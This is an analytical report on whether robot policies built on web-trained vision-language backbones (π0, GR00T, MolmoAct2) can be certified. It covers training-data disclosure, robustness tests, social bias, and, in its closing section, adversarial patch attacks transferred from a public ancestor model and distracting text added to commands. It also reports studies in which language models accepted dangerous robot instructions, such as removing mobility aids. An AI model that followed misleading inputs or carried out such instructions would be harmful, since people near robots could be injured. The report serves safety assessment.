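# Web-trained vision-language backbones in robot policies: can a component nobody can audit be certified?

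## How a web-trained model becomes part of a robot, and what a certifier asks of a component

A robot policy is a program that maps sensor readings and an instruction to movement. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy in the form of a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network that another company has trained on web images and text to caption pictures and answer questions about them. They add a part that produces motor commands, called the action head or action expert, then train the whole network on recordings of robots at work. The vision-language model inside the finished policy is called its backbone.

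A robot that can injure people needs a safety case, and assessors have long wanted to know what each part of a machine is for and how its makers built it. A web-trained backbone is hard to assess this way, partly because of what it does inside the policy.

### One control step, from camera to joints

π0, a VLA from the US company Physical Intelligence, is a convenient example, because Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, give most of its dimensions and anyone can download its trained parameters. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.) Its backbone is PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google with about 3 billion of them. The action expert adds about 300 million, so roughly nine parameters in ten started out at Google. Black and colleagues chose PaliGemma for convenience and for its small size, and they write that any pretrained vision-language model would fit the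 design.

A control step begins with two or three camera images, a command such as "fold the shirt", and the robot's current joint angles. At PaliGemma's basic resolution, each image is 224 pixels square, and the software cuts it into 256 patches. A vision encoder called SigLIP, with about 0.4 billion parameters, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). A projector then converts each vector to a length of 2,048, the length the language model uses for a piece of text. The language model can then process patches and words together as tokens in one sequence.

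The sequence passes through the language model, Gemma, which has 18 layers of width 2,048, each with an inner width of 16,384. Each layer computes a "key" and a "value" for every token. It then compares each token with the other tokens' keys to determine how much of each value to mix into that token's vector. After a few layers, the vector for an image patch also contains information about the surrounding scene and the instruction.

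π0 does not use the word that Gemma's last layer would ordinarily produce. Instead, its action expert, which also has 18 layers but is only 1,024 wide, reads the backbone's keys and values at every layer. These keys and values are the latent representation passed between the two parts. According to the published dimensions, each token produces one key and one value of 256 numbers each in every layer. That makes 9,216 numbers per token, or about seven million for three camera images, none of them labeled. The action expert sends nothing back to the backbone during the step.

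There is no standard interface between a backbone and an action head, and other designs draw this boundary elsewhere. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds one extra token to the sequence and decodes the motion from that token's final vector alone, which for PaliGemma means 2,048 numbers. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stops a much larger backbone halfway through and reads one vector of 5,120 numbers per token.

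The action expert produces its motion by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators. It starts from a block of 50 future actions filled with random noise. It computes a direction of change, v, from the current block and the latent representation, moves the block a tenth of the way in that direction, and repeats this ten times:

A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 · v, for τ from 0 to 1.

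To prepare the network for this, training blends a demonstrated motion A with noise ε to form τA + (1 − τ)ε. The network learns to predict A − ε, the straight path from the noise to the demonstration, by minimising the squared error. The backbone runs once per block, and all ten steps reuse its output.

On a consumer graphics card, the whole computation takes about 73 milliseconds: 14 for the image encoders, 32 for the rest of the pass over the observation, and 27 for the ten action steps. Robots that run at 50 commands a second execute 25 of the 50 actions before the next computation, so new camera images cannot change the motion during that half second.

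A safety assessor cares just as much about what happens to the commands. *π0.5* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes the successor model, in which the network sends target positions for the arms, gripper and torso straight to simple controllers that push each joint towards its target, with no trajectory planning or collision detection in between. A fault in the latent representation can therefore reach the motors unless the integrator adds a separate safeguard.

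π0.5 kept PaliGemma and the same layer widths. By late 2025 the company had moved on: *π*0.6* (2025) describes a version with Google's Gemma 3 4B as the backbone and an action expert of 860 million parameters.

### Why developers start from web-trained models

Developers build robot policies on web-trained models because robot data is scarce. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) describes a foundation model as a large network trained on massive, mixed, internet-scale data, which others then adapt to many tasks instead of training from scratch. Robot recordings are slow to make because a person usually has to steer the robot through each task. Physical Intelligence had over 10,000 hours of them for π0, which was exceptional in 2024 but very little compared with the billions of images and texts used to train a vision-language model. A backbone trained on that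 web data gives the robot policy a working knowledge of what a mug or a drawer looks like and which words go with it.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that nearly all the leading VLAs base their decisions on strong pretrained vision-language models. The main rival approach starts from image or video generators. *JAM*, a policy built on the image generator FLUX.2, scores 93.1% on the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, the highest of the policies compared in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026). Starting from an image generator changes little for a certifier, because it is also a large pretrained network from another company.

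### How much the web training helps

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, set the pattern. The researchers divided each dimension of movement into 256 steps and trained a vision-language model to write the step numbers as text, with no separate action head. They compared three ways of training, measuring average success on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. With a 5-billion-parameter model, training from random parameters on robot data alone gave 9% success. Fine-tuning the pretrained model, which means training it further, on robot data gave 42%. Co-fine-tuning, in which the further training mixed robot data with the original web data, gave 44%.

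The last two percentage points are a small gain, although co-fine-tuning also came out ahead with a 55-billion-parameter model. The jump from 9% to 42% is the result that has held up, and the 2026 studies in the table repeat it with newer backbones.

| Study | Backbone | Test | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brohan and colleagues | PaLI-X, 5B | Real robot, unfamiliar conditions | 9% | 42% |
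| Zhang and colleagues | PaliGemma | SimplerEnv (simulated) | 14.5% | 55.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SimplerEnv | 18.2% | 46.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | SimplerEnv | 19.4% | 45.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | LIBERO-10 (simulated) | 66.6% | 92.4% |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | RoboCasa (simulated humanoid) | 20.3% | 49.5% |

The rows for Qwen3-VL-4B come from *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and use a very simple action head. With a larger action head, the gap shrank a little but stayed above 20 points on all three tests.

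These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of pretraining. Nobody who had only robot data would choose a network with billions of parameters, so the "from scratch" models are a weak baseline. The *RT-2* experiments include a fairer one, RT-1, an earlier policy with 35 million parameters that learned from the same robot data. RT-2 did about as well as RT-1 on tasks seen in training and succeeded about twice as often on unfamiliar ones. Web pretraining let RT-2 use the movements in its robot data in new situations, but Brohan and colleagues stress that it added no new movements.

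Later work also suggests that web training mostly supplies recognition and the understanding of instructions. When Physical Intelligence started π0.5 from PaliGemma but left web data out of its further training, scores on household chores did not change significantly. The robot did become worse at picking out kinds of object that were absent from its robot data, such as a funnel or a pill bottle. *From Intention to Execution* (2025), which used a set of 50 simulated tasks, found that policies in unfamiliar scenes often selected the right target but made errors in the movement. An employer who wants a robot for one fixed task may not need much recognition or understanding of instructions, but these abilities are a selling point of general-purpose robots.

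Pretraining on robot data, by contrast, is sometimes unnecessary. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a chess-playing arm, a model that started from plain PaliGemma reached 60% success after 10,000 demonstrations, the same as π0.5, which had already been pretrained on robot data. This result is partial and covers only one dataset size. *Rho* (2026) did find a benefit, of about four points at most. Average success on the simulated LIBERO tasks was 92.4% without robot pretraining, 94.3% with robot data, and 96.3% with robot data plus image-and-text examples about physical scenes.

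A better backbone apparently makes a better robot, at least at the largest scale tested. Yu and colleagues froze backbones of 2 to 552 billion parameters, so that training could not alter them, and gave each the same action head and demonstrations. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects and surroundings after training, the largest scored 45.1% and the best of the others 31.3%. Among those others, size was a poor guide to performance. One 32-billion-parameter model scored 22.8%, while a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 29.3%.

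Their trials on a real two-armed robot are small but bear directly on safety. The robot plugged in a phone charger in 9 of 10 trials with the largest backbone and in 4 of 10 with a 2-billion-parameter one. When the charger or socket was moved, the policy with the small backbone also triggered several safety stops because the arms came too close, while the policy with the large one triggered none. The two policies had shown similar errors when predicting held-out demonstration data, so this usual offline measure gave little indication that changing the backbone would change how the robot moved around obstacles.

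The published test scores developers might use to choose a backbone may not predict how well it will work in a robot. Zhang and colleagues compared nine backbones' scores on general image-and-text tests with their success on robot tasks. On Calvin, a benchmark of task sequences, the two rose together, with a correlation of 0.84. On SimplerEnv and LIBERO the correlations were −0.36 and −0.19, which show no clear relation with only nine models. KosMos-2, the smallest of the nine, beat every model of the much stronger Qwen family on SimplerEnv. The general scores are rough, because Zhang and colleagues had to estimate them from different tests for different model families, and all the robot tasks were simulated. Anyone using a backbone's general scores as safety evidence would still have to show that they predict something about the robot.

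### What a certifier asks of a component

Certification is a formal decision that a product meets the safety requirements for its use. An aviation authority makes that decision for an aircraft type before the aircraft may carry passengers. For much industrial machinery, the manufacturer itself signs a declaration that the product meets the requirements, sometimes after an outside assessment, and must keep the evidence available. "Certifier" here means whoever must be convinced that the product meets the requirements.

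Certifiers approve whole products, but they examine components because the argument for approving a product depends on them. To a certifier, a component is a part with a defined boundary, an identified version, known inputs and outputs, and a share of the product's safety requirements. A hazard analysis determines that share. Engineers list the ways the product could hurt someone, trace each one to the functions that could cause or prevent it, and give each function a grade, called an assurance level, on a scale specific to their industry. Each component that carries out a function gets that function's grade, unless the design prevents the component from affecting the function.

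| Field | Scale | Lowest to highest | What sets the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Development assurance level (DAL) | E to A | How severe the effect of a failure would be |
| General functional safety | Safety integrity level (SIL) | 1 to 4 | How much risk the function must remove |
| Cars | Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) | A to D | Severity, exposure, and whether the driver could still control the car |
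| Machinery | Performance level (PL) | a to e | Severity, exposure, and the chance of avoiding harm |

For hardware, a level translates partly into a permitted failure rate, which a laboratory can measure by running, say, a thousand relays until they wear out. Software faults are present from the first day and appear whenever the right input arrives, so for software the level mainly sets how much care the developers must take and prove. Under DO-178C, aviation's software standard, level C tests must exercise every statement in the program. Level B tests must also take every decision both ways, and level A tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Such rules assume that a program's behaviour comes from its written code. A neural network's behaviour comes from its billions of parameters, and almost any input exercises all of its code, which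 is a short series of multiplications and additions.

A certifier normally wants three things for a component: a specification, a record of how its developers made it, and evidence that it meets the specification. For a conventional component, such as a monitor that limits the speed of a robot arm, the specification might require it to cut motor power within a tenth of a second when the tool moves faster than 250 millimetres per second. The record includes plans, reviews, corrections and version history. The evidence is typically tests and analyses that someone can trace to each requirement. Certifiers want the record because testing cannot cover every input, and a disciplined, documented process gives some reason to trust the component on untested inputs. A developer receives assurance credit when a certifier accepts that existing evidence already satisfies a requirement, so the developer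 need not produce that evidence again.

Google built PaliGemma, the backbone of π0, for captioning and answering questions, and a robot maker's certifier can see only what Google has published about its training. A specification for the backbone would have to state what the seven million numbers of the latent representation should be for a given scene and command, but those numbers acquired their meaning only when Physical Intelligence trained the action expert to use them. Without a specification, the certifier has nothing to test the backbone against. The success rates above measure whole policies on particular tasks, and the backbone's own scores are a doubtful substitute for such a test.

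A robot maker needs to know what evidence a developer can offer, and a certifier can accept, when the record of how a component was made is unavailable and nobody can write down what the component is supposed to do. These gaps don't show that π0 is unsafe or that PaliGemma is badly made. Industries that have reused other people's software for decades have worked on parts of this problem.

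## What developers disclose about backbone training data, and the fully open alternatives

A certifier who cannot get a specification for a backbone may still hope for a record of how its developers made it, and for a neural network, the training data is a large part of that record. Developers share this data to very different degrees. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and an open-data model comes with its training data too. Many developers describe their data by type or number of hours but don't let anyone download it.

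Robot policies complicate the matter because one policy can contain several pretrained networks, each with its own history.

### Where current policies come from

Physical Intelligence lists π0.7, from April 2026, as its newest named model. According to *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the model's backbone started as Google's Gemma 3 4B, which also supplied its 0.4-billion-parameter image encoder. Google offers Gemma 3's parameters for download but has not released the training data.

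Ai and colleagues describe their own training data by type: demonstrations on many kinds of robot, recordings of earlier models performing tasks, including their failures, public robot datasets, and first-person video of people doing tasks. They also added web data for locating objects, answering questions about images, captioning videos and predicting text. An assessor could ask Physical Intelligence about the recordings it made, but would have to ask Google about the images and text used to train Gemma 3.

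Besides Gemma 3, π0.7 inherits a network that supplies goal images, which the policy can take as part of its instructions. Given the current camera images and the next step, such as "open the fridge door", this network generates images of how the scene should look a moment later. Physical Intelligence built it from BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter image generator and editor more than three times the size of the backbone. When the robot uses goal images, it requests new ones whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed. Ai and colleagues also put many generated images into the policy's training data so that the policy would learn to cope with flaws in the images. BAGEL's web training can therefore influence the robot's motion through the goal images used in training and those used during operation, and an assessor who asked only about Gemma would miss both.

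During training, the backbone of π0.7 learns to predict motions written as FAST tokens, short codes that a small, separately trained program called an action tokenizer produces from robot movements. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in *MolmoAct2* that the published FAST tokenizer comes without a full account of the movements used to train it.

NVIDIA presents GR00T N1.7 as an open model with 3 billion parameters. Its backbone, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, is also an NVIDIA product, but the backbone's model card lists its base model as Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A robot maker who adopts GR00T N1.7 therefore gets a model that Alibaba trained on web data and NVIDIA trained further, first to reason about physical scenes and then to control robots. NVIDIA says it pretrained the policy on about 32,000 hours of real recordings and 8,000 hours of simulation.

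Fang and colleagues class the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL as open in weights only. NVIDIA can document what it added to the 2-billion-parameter version, but Alibaba did the web training underneath. Someone buying an NVIDIA-branded component could easily overlook this, since the evidence is one line in the model card of one of its subcomponents.

The answer also changes between versions. The GR00T release of June 2025 had a different backbone, NVIDIA's own Eagle model (NVIDIA, *GR00T N1.5*, 2025). In November 2026 the company introduced GR00T 2 (Docca, *Practice Makes Precise*, 2026). GR00T 2 is a world action model, which predicts future camera images together with the robot's actions.

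Some of the data for GR00T 2 is public. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, puts the model's pretraining data at about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, and 23,500 hours of people steering robots remotely. By mid-November, NVIDIA had released 100,000 hours of first-person video, equal to about a quarter of the human video used in training, and it planned to publish the model's parameters and code in December. In a controlled comparison, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as NVIDIA increased the amount of human video.

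Other policies are available only as a service. Fang and colleagues count Google's Gemini Robotics among the policies whose data, training methods and parameters are all proprietary. Physical Intelligence, which released the parameters of π0 and π0.5, now also sells access to newer models that run on its own computers. Customers upload recordings, the company's system fine-tunes a model on them, and customers then send camera images over the network and receive motions in return. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), the company's announcement, names neither the model on offer nor its backbone, and presents the company's ability to replace the underlying models quickly as an advantage.

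Some of these uses are outside the laboratory. Actor, a Physical Intelligence partner, operates an autonomous wheel loader that fills a dump truck at a commercial site with nobody in the cab. General-purpose chatbot models are also entering robot control. 易 reports a score of 74.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on RoboLab-120, a robot benchmark, although a single computation took 18.56 seconds. A robot maker who uses a hosted model cannot keep a copy of the component, and so has less to show a certifier than one who downloads π0.

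The table gives the ancestry of five policies. "Described" means the developer states the types or amounts of data but does not offer all of it for download.

| Policy | Pretrained networks inside it | Data behind those networks | Data the policy's developer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | PaliGemma (Gemma language model, SigLIP image encoder) | Not downloadable | Described |
| π0.7 | Gemma 3 4B with its image encoder; BAGEL for goal images | Not downloadable for Gemma 3 | Described |
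| GR00T N1.7 | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, further trained as Cosmos-Reason2-2B | Not downloadable for Qwen3-VL | Described |
| Gemini Robotics | Google's Gemini family | Proprietary | Proprietary |
| MolmoAct2 | SigLIP 2 image encoder; apparently a Qwen3 language model | Not part of the release | Downloadable |

### How far down MolmoAct2 is open

MolmoAct2 is the most serious of these attempts at a robot policy with open data. In May 2026 the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit research organisation, released the model's parameters, its training code and what Fang and colleagues call "complete training data".

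MolmoAct2's backbone, Molmo2-ER, is a version of the institute's vision-language model Molmo2 with extra training in spatial reasoning. Molmo2 follows Molmo, which the institute published in 2024 with a dataset called PixMo. The released image-and-text corpus for MolmoAct2 has about 12.5 million samples: 8.3 million from Molmo2, 3.3 million on spatial and robot-related reasoning, and about a million that are text only.

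Most of the robot data comes from three collections. The institute and a partner company recorded 720 hours of a two-armed robot doing household, factory and coffee-shop tasks. Another 184 hours come from 377 people who had posted recordings of a cheap hobby arm online. The third collection is 74,604 recorded attempts filtered from DROID, a public dataset of a Franka industrial arm at work in many places. The institute also trained its own version of the FAST tokenizer on a million movement sequences and released those sequences too, to close the gap that Fang and colleagues had found in the original.

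The published data does not include what other developers used to train the networks the institute built on. MolmoAct2 uses SigLIP 2, an image encoder from Google, and the published corpus covers only the training done after SigLIP 2 became part of Molmo2. Alibaba apparently trained the language model, since Fang and colleagues started from a 4-billion-parameter Molmo2 checkpoint and cite the same work for it as for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The 12.5 million published samples are few compared with the billions of images and texts usually used to train a vision-language model. Most of the web training therefore probably took place before the institute adopted these two networks, and outsiders cannot examine it.

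Other models also helped make the published data. Many of the robot recordings had poor written instructions, so the institute had Qwen3.5-27B, another Alibaba model, write new ones from sample frames and the original instructions. This raised the share of distinct instructions from 22% to 46%. The institute chose among the hobbyists' recordings using TOPReward, a score computed from a model's token probabilities. Language models wrote some of the reasoning examples in the backbone's corpus. A variant called MolmoAct2-Think learns to predict how far away things are, and its training targets are estimates from a network called Depth Anything V2 rather than depth sensor measurements.

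An assessor can read all these labels and check them against the recordings, which is an advantage over a closed dataset. But if many labels share the same error, the cause may be how Alibaba trained Qwen3.5, which the published data won't show.

"Complete" fairly describes the data for everything the institute trained itself, but not for the policy as a whole. A robot maker who told a certifier that all of MolmoAct2's training data was available for inspection would be wrong about the image encoder, and probably about the language model.

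### Whether open-data policies perform as well

Going by the published results, a robot maker would lose little performance by choosing a policy with better-documented training data. Fang and colleagues tested MolmoAct2 against π0.5, whose developers released the parameters but withheld the data.

| Test | MolmoAct2 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated, after fine-tuning) | 97.2% | 96.9% |
| RoboEval (simulated two-armed robot, after fine-tuning) | 44.3% | 40.5% |
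| MolmoSpaces (simulated) | 37.7% | 34.5% |
| MolmoBot (simulated) | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| Real Franka arm, unfamiliar objects and rooms | 87.1% | 45.2% |

GR00T N1.7 scored 97.0% on LIBERO, about the same as the other two policies. With 2,000 attempts per policy, differences of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

MolmoAct2 outperformed π0.5 on the real Franka arm by a margin too large to be due to chance. Each policy made 15 attempts at each of five tasks, with objects neither had seen in training and an external camera in a random position. MolmoAct2 put a knife in a box in 93.3% of attempts, and π0.5 did so in 26.7%. Both policies had been fine-tuned on DROID recordings of the same type of arm.

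MolmoAct2 also came first on seven of eight tasks with a real two-armed robot, with 50 attempts per task. It averaged 50.1%, about 15 points ahead of the next-best policy, OpenVLA-OFT. On the hobby arm it scored 56.7%, counting partial credit, compared with 45.3% for a version of π0 that Fang and colleagues had fine-tuned and 2.3% for SmolVLA.

Fang and colleagues ran these tests on their own model, MolmoAct2, and MolmoBot comes from the same institute. MolmoAct2 lost some of the comparisons. In MolmoSpaces, it succeeded in 9.5% of attempts to open things, against 22.7% for π0.5. When putting a block in a box with the hobby arm, it scored 33.3%, against 90.0% for π0.

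The results also do not show that open data makes a policy better. MolmoAct2 and π0.5 differ in backbone, robot recordings and the design of the action expert, and any of these differences could explain the gap. In one experiment that isolates the backbone, the researchers trained Molmo2 and Molmo2-ER in the same way on LIBERO's hardest group of tasks, with no separate action expert. The success rate rose from 77.6% with Molmo2 to 83.6% with Molmo2-ER, so training on 3.3 million published samples noticeably improved the backbone.

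The success rates in the table don't measure safety. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replayed the LIBERO attempts of 18 policies and checked each attempt against physical limits, including a contact force of 200 newtons, a shift of 5 millimetres for objects the robot should leave alone, and a tilt of 15 degrees for an object it is carrying. Fifteen of the policies completed more than 90% of their tasks, yet between 18% and 28% of their attempts broke at least one limit. π0.5 completed 96.6% of its tasks and stayed within the limits in 77.6% of its attempts. GR00T N1.7 had a success rate 24.8 percentage points higher than the older OpenVLA, but stayed within the limits less often (72.0% of attempts, compared with 77.4%).

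The limits stand in for real hazards, and the simulated scenes contain no people. Even so, a certifier should give little weight to a 97% score on LIBERO, whether the policy's data is open or closed.

### What an assessor can do with the data

The most obvious use of open data is to check it for defects, and the institute found several when cleaning public datasets. One dataset had only 104 different instructions for 39,350 recorded attempts. Hobbyists had left labels such as "lerobot_test" on real demonstrations. DROID contained failed attempts and long stretches in which the robot stood still. A policy trained on such recordings could learn the pauses and failures along with the skill. Closed datasets may well contain similar defects, but only their owners can check for them.

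An assessor can also check how thoroughly the developer screened the data. The institute put the hobbyists' recordings through four filters. It removed corrupted files, then datasets made for evaluation, then anything with an unsuitable licence. Finally, it sampled three attempts from each remaining dataset and kept the dataset if their average TOPReward score was high enough. The datasets in this collection average about 31 attempts each, so roughly one attempt in ten was scored. Whether that is enough depends on the use, but the data is public, so an assessor who wants more can score the rest.

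Open training data also makes it possible to check whether a test was new to the model. Test results are weaker evidence if the model has already trained on similar cases. Molmo2-ER averaged 63.8% on 13 tests of spatial and robot-related reasoning, compared with 46.8% for Molmo2, 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 61.3% for the best version of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

The published list of training data shows that the corpus includes data closely related to some of those tests. It includes questions from the SAT collection, which also supplies one of the tests, and the score on that test rose from 50.0% to 78.0%. It also includes all the pointing examples from the RoboPoint project, which produced the Where2Place test, and the score on that test rose from 18.0% to 54.0%. Scores changed little on ERQA (46.3% to 46.8%) and OpenEQA (46.9% to 44.7%), which have no obviously related data in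 the corpus.

The pattern is not consistent. Scores also rose by more than 20 points on BLINK and CV-Bench, which have no obviously related training data, and did not change on RefSpatial, which does. Related training data is also different from leaked test questions. Still, part of the improvement may come from practice on similar questions. Anyone can investigate further by searching the corpus for duplicates, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for GPT-5.

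With a closed dataset, an assessor has to rely on the developer's word. Ai and colleagues report that they kept the robot's own attempts at their generalization tests out of π0.7's training data, but they admit that the data is so broad that they find it hard to say how new a test instruction is. If they find this hard with their own recordings, they can hardly judge what web data Gemma 3 was trained on before they received it. A published summary of the training data, which some laws now require, would not answer such a question either.

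Deleting a bad item from the dataset does not remove its effect from the trained parameters, so the developer has to train again from the stage at which the item entered. Fang and colleagues report that MolmoAct2 took about 5,760 hours on NVIDIA H100 processors for the first stage of robot training, 2,304 for the second, which adds the action expert, and 1,152 to fine-tune the result for the Franka arm. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the total of 9,216 hours would cost about $28,000. A company that sells robots could pay that, but it would then have to test the new model.

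That sum covers only items that entered during robot training. An item in Molmo2's own data would also require repeating the vision-language training, at a cost these figures leave out. If the problem lies in what SigLIP 2 or the language model learned before the institute received it, only the original developer has the data needed to repeat that training. Even a published dataset may not be enough for a rerun, because if it consists of links to web images, anyone who collects it later will miss those that have gone offline.

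There is also far more data than people can read. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of the 12.5 million image-and-text samples would need about 35,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work, before starting on the robot recordings. Assessors would have to search for problems they already suspect and read random samples of the rest. That is a reasonable way to find mislabelled recordings, which are common, but it is much less likely to find a handful of harmful examples among millions, and a reader might not recognise a deliberately planted one.

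## Faults a backbone can bring into a robot, and why tests can miss them

Web training data can give a backbone unintended faults as well as deliberately planted ones. The data leaves some things out, links others that don't belong together, and reflects prejudices about groups of people. A network trained on it may also react strongly to stray words or printed patterns that a person would ignore.

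All these faults reach the motors through the latent representation, the vectors the backbone produces from what the robot sees. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), developers usually freeze the image encoder during robot training or adjust it only lightly, partly to keep what it learned from the web. If the backbone turns two different scenes into nearly the same vectors, the robot will make nearly the same movement in both.

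### Gaps and wrong associations

The web images used to train a backbone include many mugs, but probably few photographed from a robot's wrist with a gripper blocking part of the view. The backbone can also learn to rely on the wrong cue, such as an object's usual location instead of its appearance.

Researchers look for such weaknesses by taking a benchmark that policies have nearly mastered and changing one thing at a time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten policies on the simulated LIBERO tasks, varying the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of the objects. The table shows success rates for four of the policies, including UniVLA, another openly available policy.

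| Policy | Unchanged | Camera moved | New starting pose | New lighting | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 26.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 61.0% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 71.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 81.5% |

Some of the damage depends on the robot maker's choices rather than on the backbone. After the external camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of attempts with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one, although both versions have the same backbone.

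Rewording the instruction did OpenVLA-OFT little harm, apparently because it made little use of the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked policies for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object. In many LIBERO tasks the scene alone shows what to do, so a policy can score well without using the instruction, and the standard test can't distinguish it from a policy that does use it. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that scores above 90% largely reflect rote memorisation.

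Later policies perform better under some of these changes. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports LIBERO-Plus scores of 98.3% under new lighting, but 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% from a new starting pose.

Chen, Li and colleagues published a broader test, *LIBERO-MOR*, in November 2026, with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. They ran each of seven policies 13,400 times. Under these disturbances, π0.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to an average of 62.7%, and GR00T N1.7's fell from 95.0% to 57.4%.

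Some failures are much larger than these averages suggest. π0.5 kept about two thirds of its normal success under mild motion blur and less than 1% under strong blur. TBD-VLA, a newer policy, kept about 68% at every strength of blur. On undisturbed tasks the two scored 97.0% and 95.5%, so a certifier could not predict this difference from those scores.

None of this proves that the backbone is at fault, because the tests score whole policies. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) kept every object and location familiar but paired colours and positions in new ways. Policies would, for example, grasp the top object whatever the instruction said, which the paper attributes to accidental correlations in the training data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026)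 describes a training method that makes policies much less sensitive to visual changes but leaves them weak on new instructions and starting poses.

If different robot training can remove a weakness, an assessor can't assume the web data caused it. To separate the effects of the web data and the robot training, someone would have to repeat these tests with different backbones and keep everything else the same, much as Lin and colleagues did for ordinary success rates.

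### Social bias

Captions and articles on the web link people's appearance to jobs, wealth and crime, and a backbone can learn those links. These links matter when a robot has to pick out a person, for example to hand something to "the doctor".

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early demonstration with a robot system that used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The system identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of other people, and chose women as "doctors" less often than men. SigLIP, the image encoder in π0, learned in a similar way but from different data, so the CLIP result is a good reason to test SigLIP but isn't evidence about SigLIP itself.

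Azeem and colleagues asked several language models to make decisions for a robot, such as how close to come to a person, what facial expression to show, and how to act in rescue and home-assistance tasks. The models labelled people untrustworthy when they were described as "gypsy" or "mute", but not when they were described as "European" or "able-bodied". The models also accepted dangerous instructions, including one to take away people's mobility aids.

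Better recognition does not remove bias. *Melange* (2026) measured bias in 23 models that process images and text, and tested seven of them on identifying which person in a picture had a given attribute. Their accuracy ranged from 85% for religion to nearly 100% for gender. Counting only the pictures they identified correctly barely changed their fairness scores.

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested each model on more than 100,000 face-question pairs. Models routinely inferred threat, illness or profession from a face when they should have declined to answer. The worst model did so on 99% of the questions that could not be answered from its input.

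Differences between groups looked small in percentage points but could be large as ratios. If a model wrongly classifies 0.2% of one group and 1% of another as threatening, the gap is 0.8 percentage points, but the second group's error rate is five times as high.

*Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) describes a test closer to the use of a working robot. Three OpenAI models chose routes for a robot that brought documents to human-resources staff. Over 100 runs, the models consistently sent it to the same employee, whatever the document type. The researchers suggest that her apparent age, gender and cultural background made her look more experienced. That is plausible, but the consistent preference could have other causes.

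All of these experiments test answers in words or choices between options, and none measures how a VLA moves near people. A more direct danger would be a backbone that recognises some people less reliably than others. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which person detectors for social robots were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. A robot policy with the same weakness might fail to leave room for a child. Tests on LIBERO would not reveal this because its scenes contain no people.

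### Misleading words and patterns

A policy that uses a language model to process instructions can inherit that model's susceptibility to misleading text. Chen and colleagues tested a simple case by adding distracting content to the command. Even with the mildest additions, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.5% of its normal success rate and AVA-VLA, a related policy, kept 1.6%. The other five policies kept roughly 60% to 73%.

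This is odd, since instructions had seemed to have almost no effect on OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Plus. Chen and colleagues suggest examining how the model formats instructions, what it attends to and what its training covered. They changed only the command, so their results don't show what happens when the words appear on a label or a screen in the camera's view.

Printed patterns can also mislead a policy. An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to make a neural network misread the image around it. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) made patches using only a public vision-language model, then tried them on robot policies descended from it. Each patch covered 5% of the image at a random position. For comparison, they covered the same area with random noise.

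| Policy | Original backbone | No patch | Random noise | Patch made on the original backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B | 68.8% | 49.0% | 33.2% |
| UniVLA | Prismatic-7B | 93.1% | 67.6% | 46.0% |
| π0.5 | PaliGemma | 96.6% | 94.6% | 93.6% |

OpenVLA lost about 20 percentage points to random noise alone, so covering part of the view explains more than half of its loss. OpenVLA's remaining 16 points and UniVLA's remaining 22 apparently come from a weakness that both policies inherited from Prismatic-7B.

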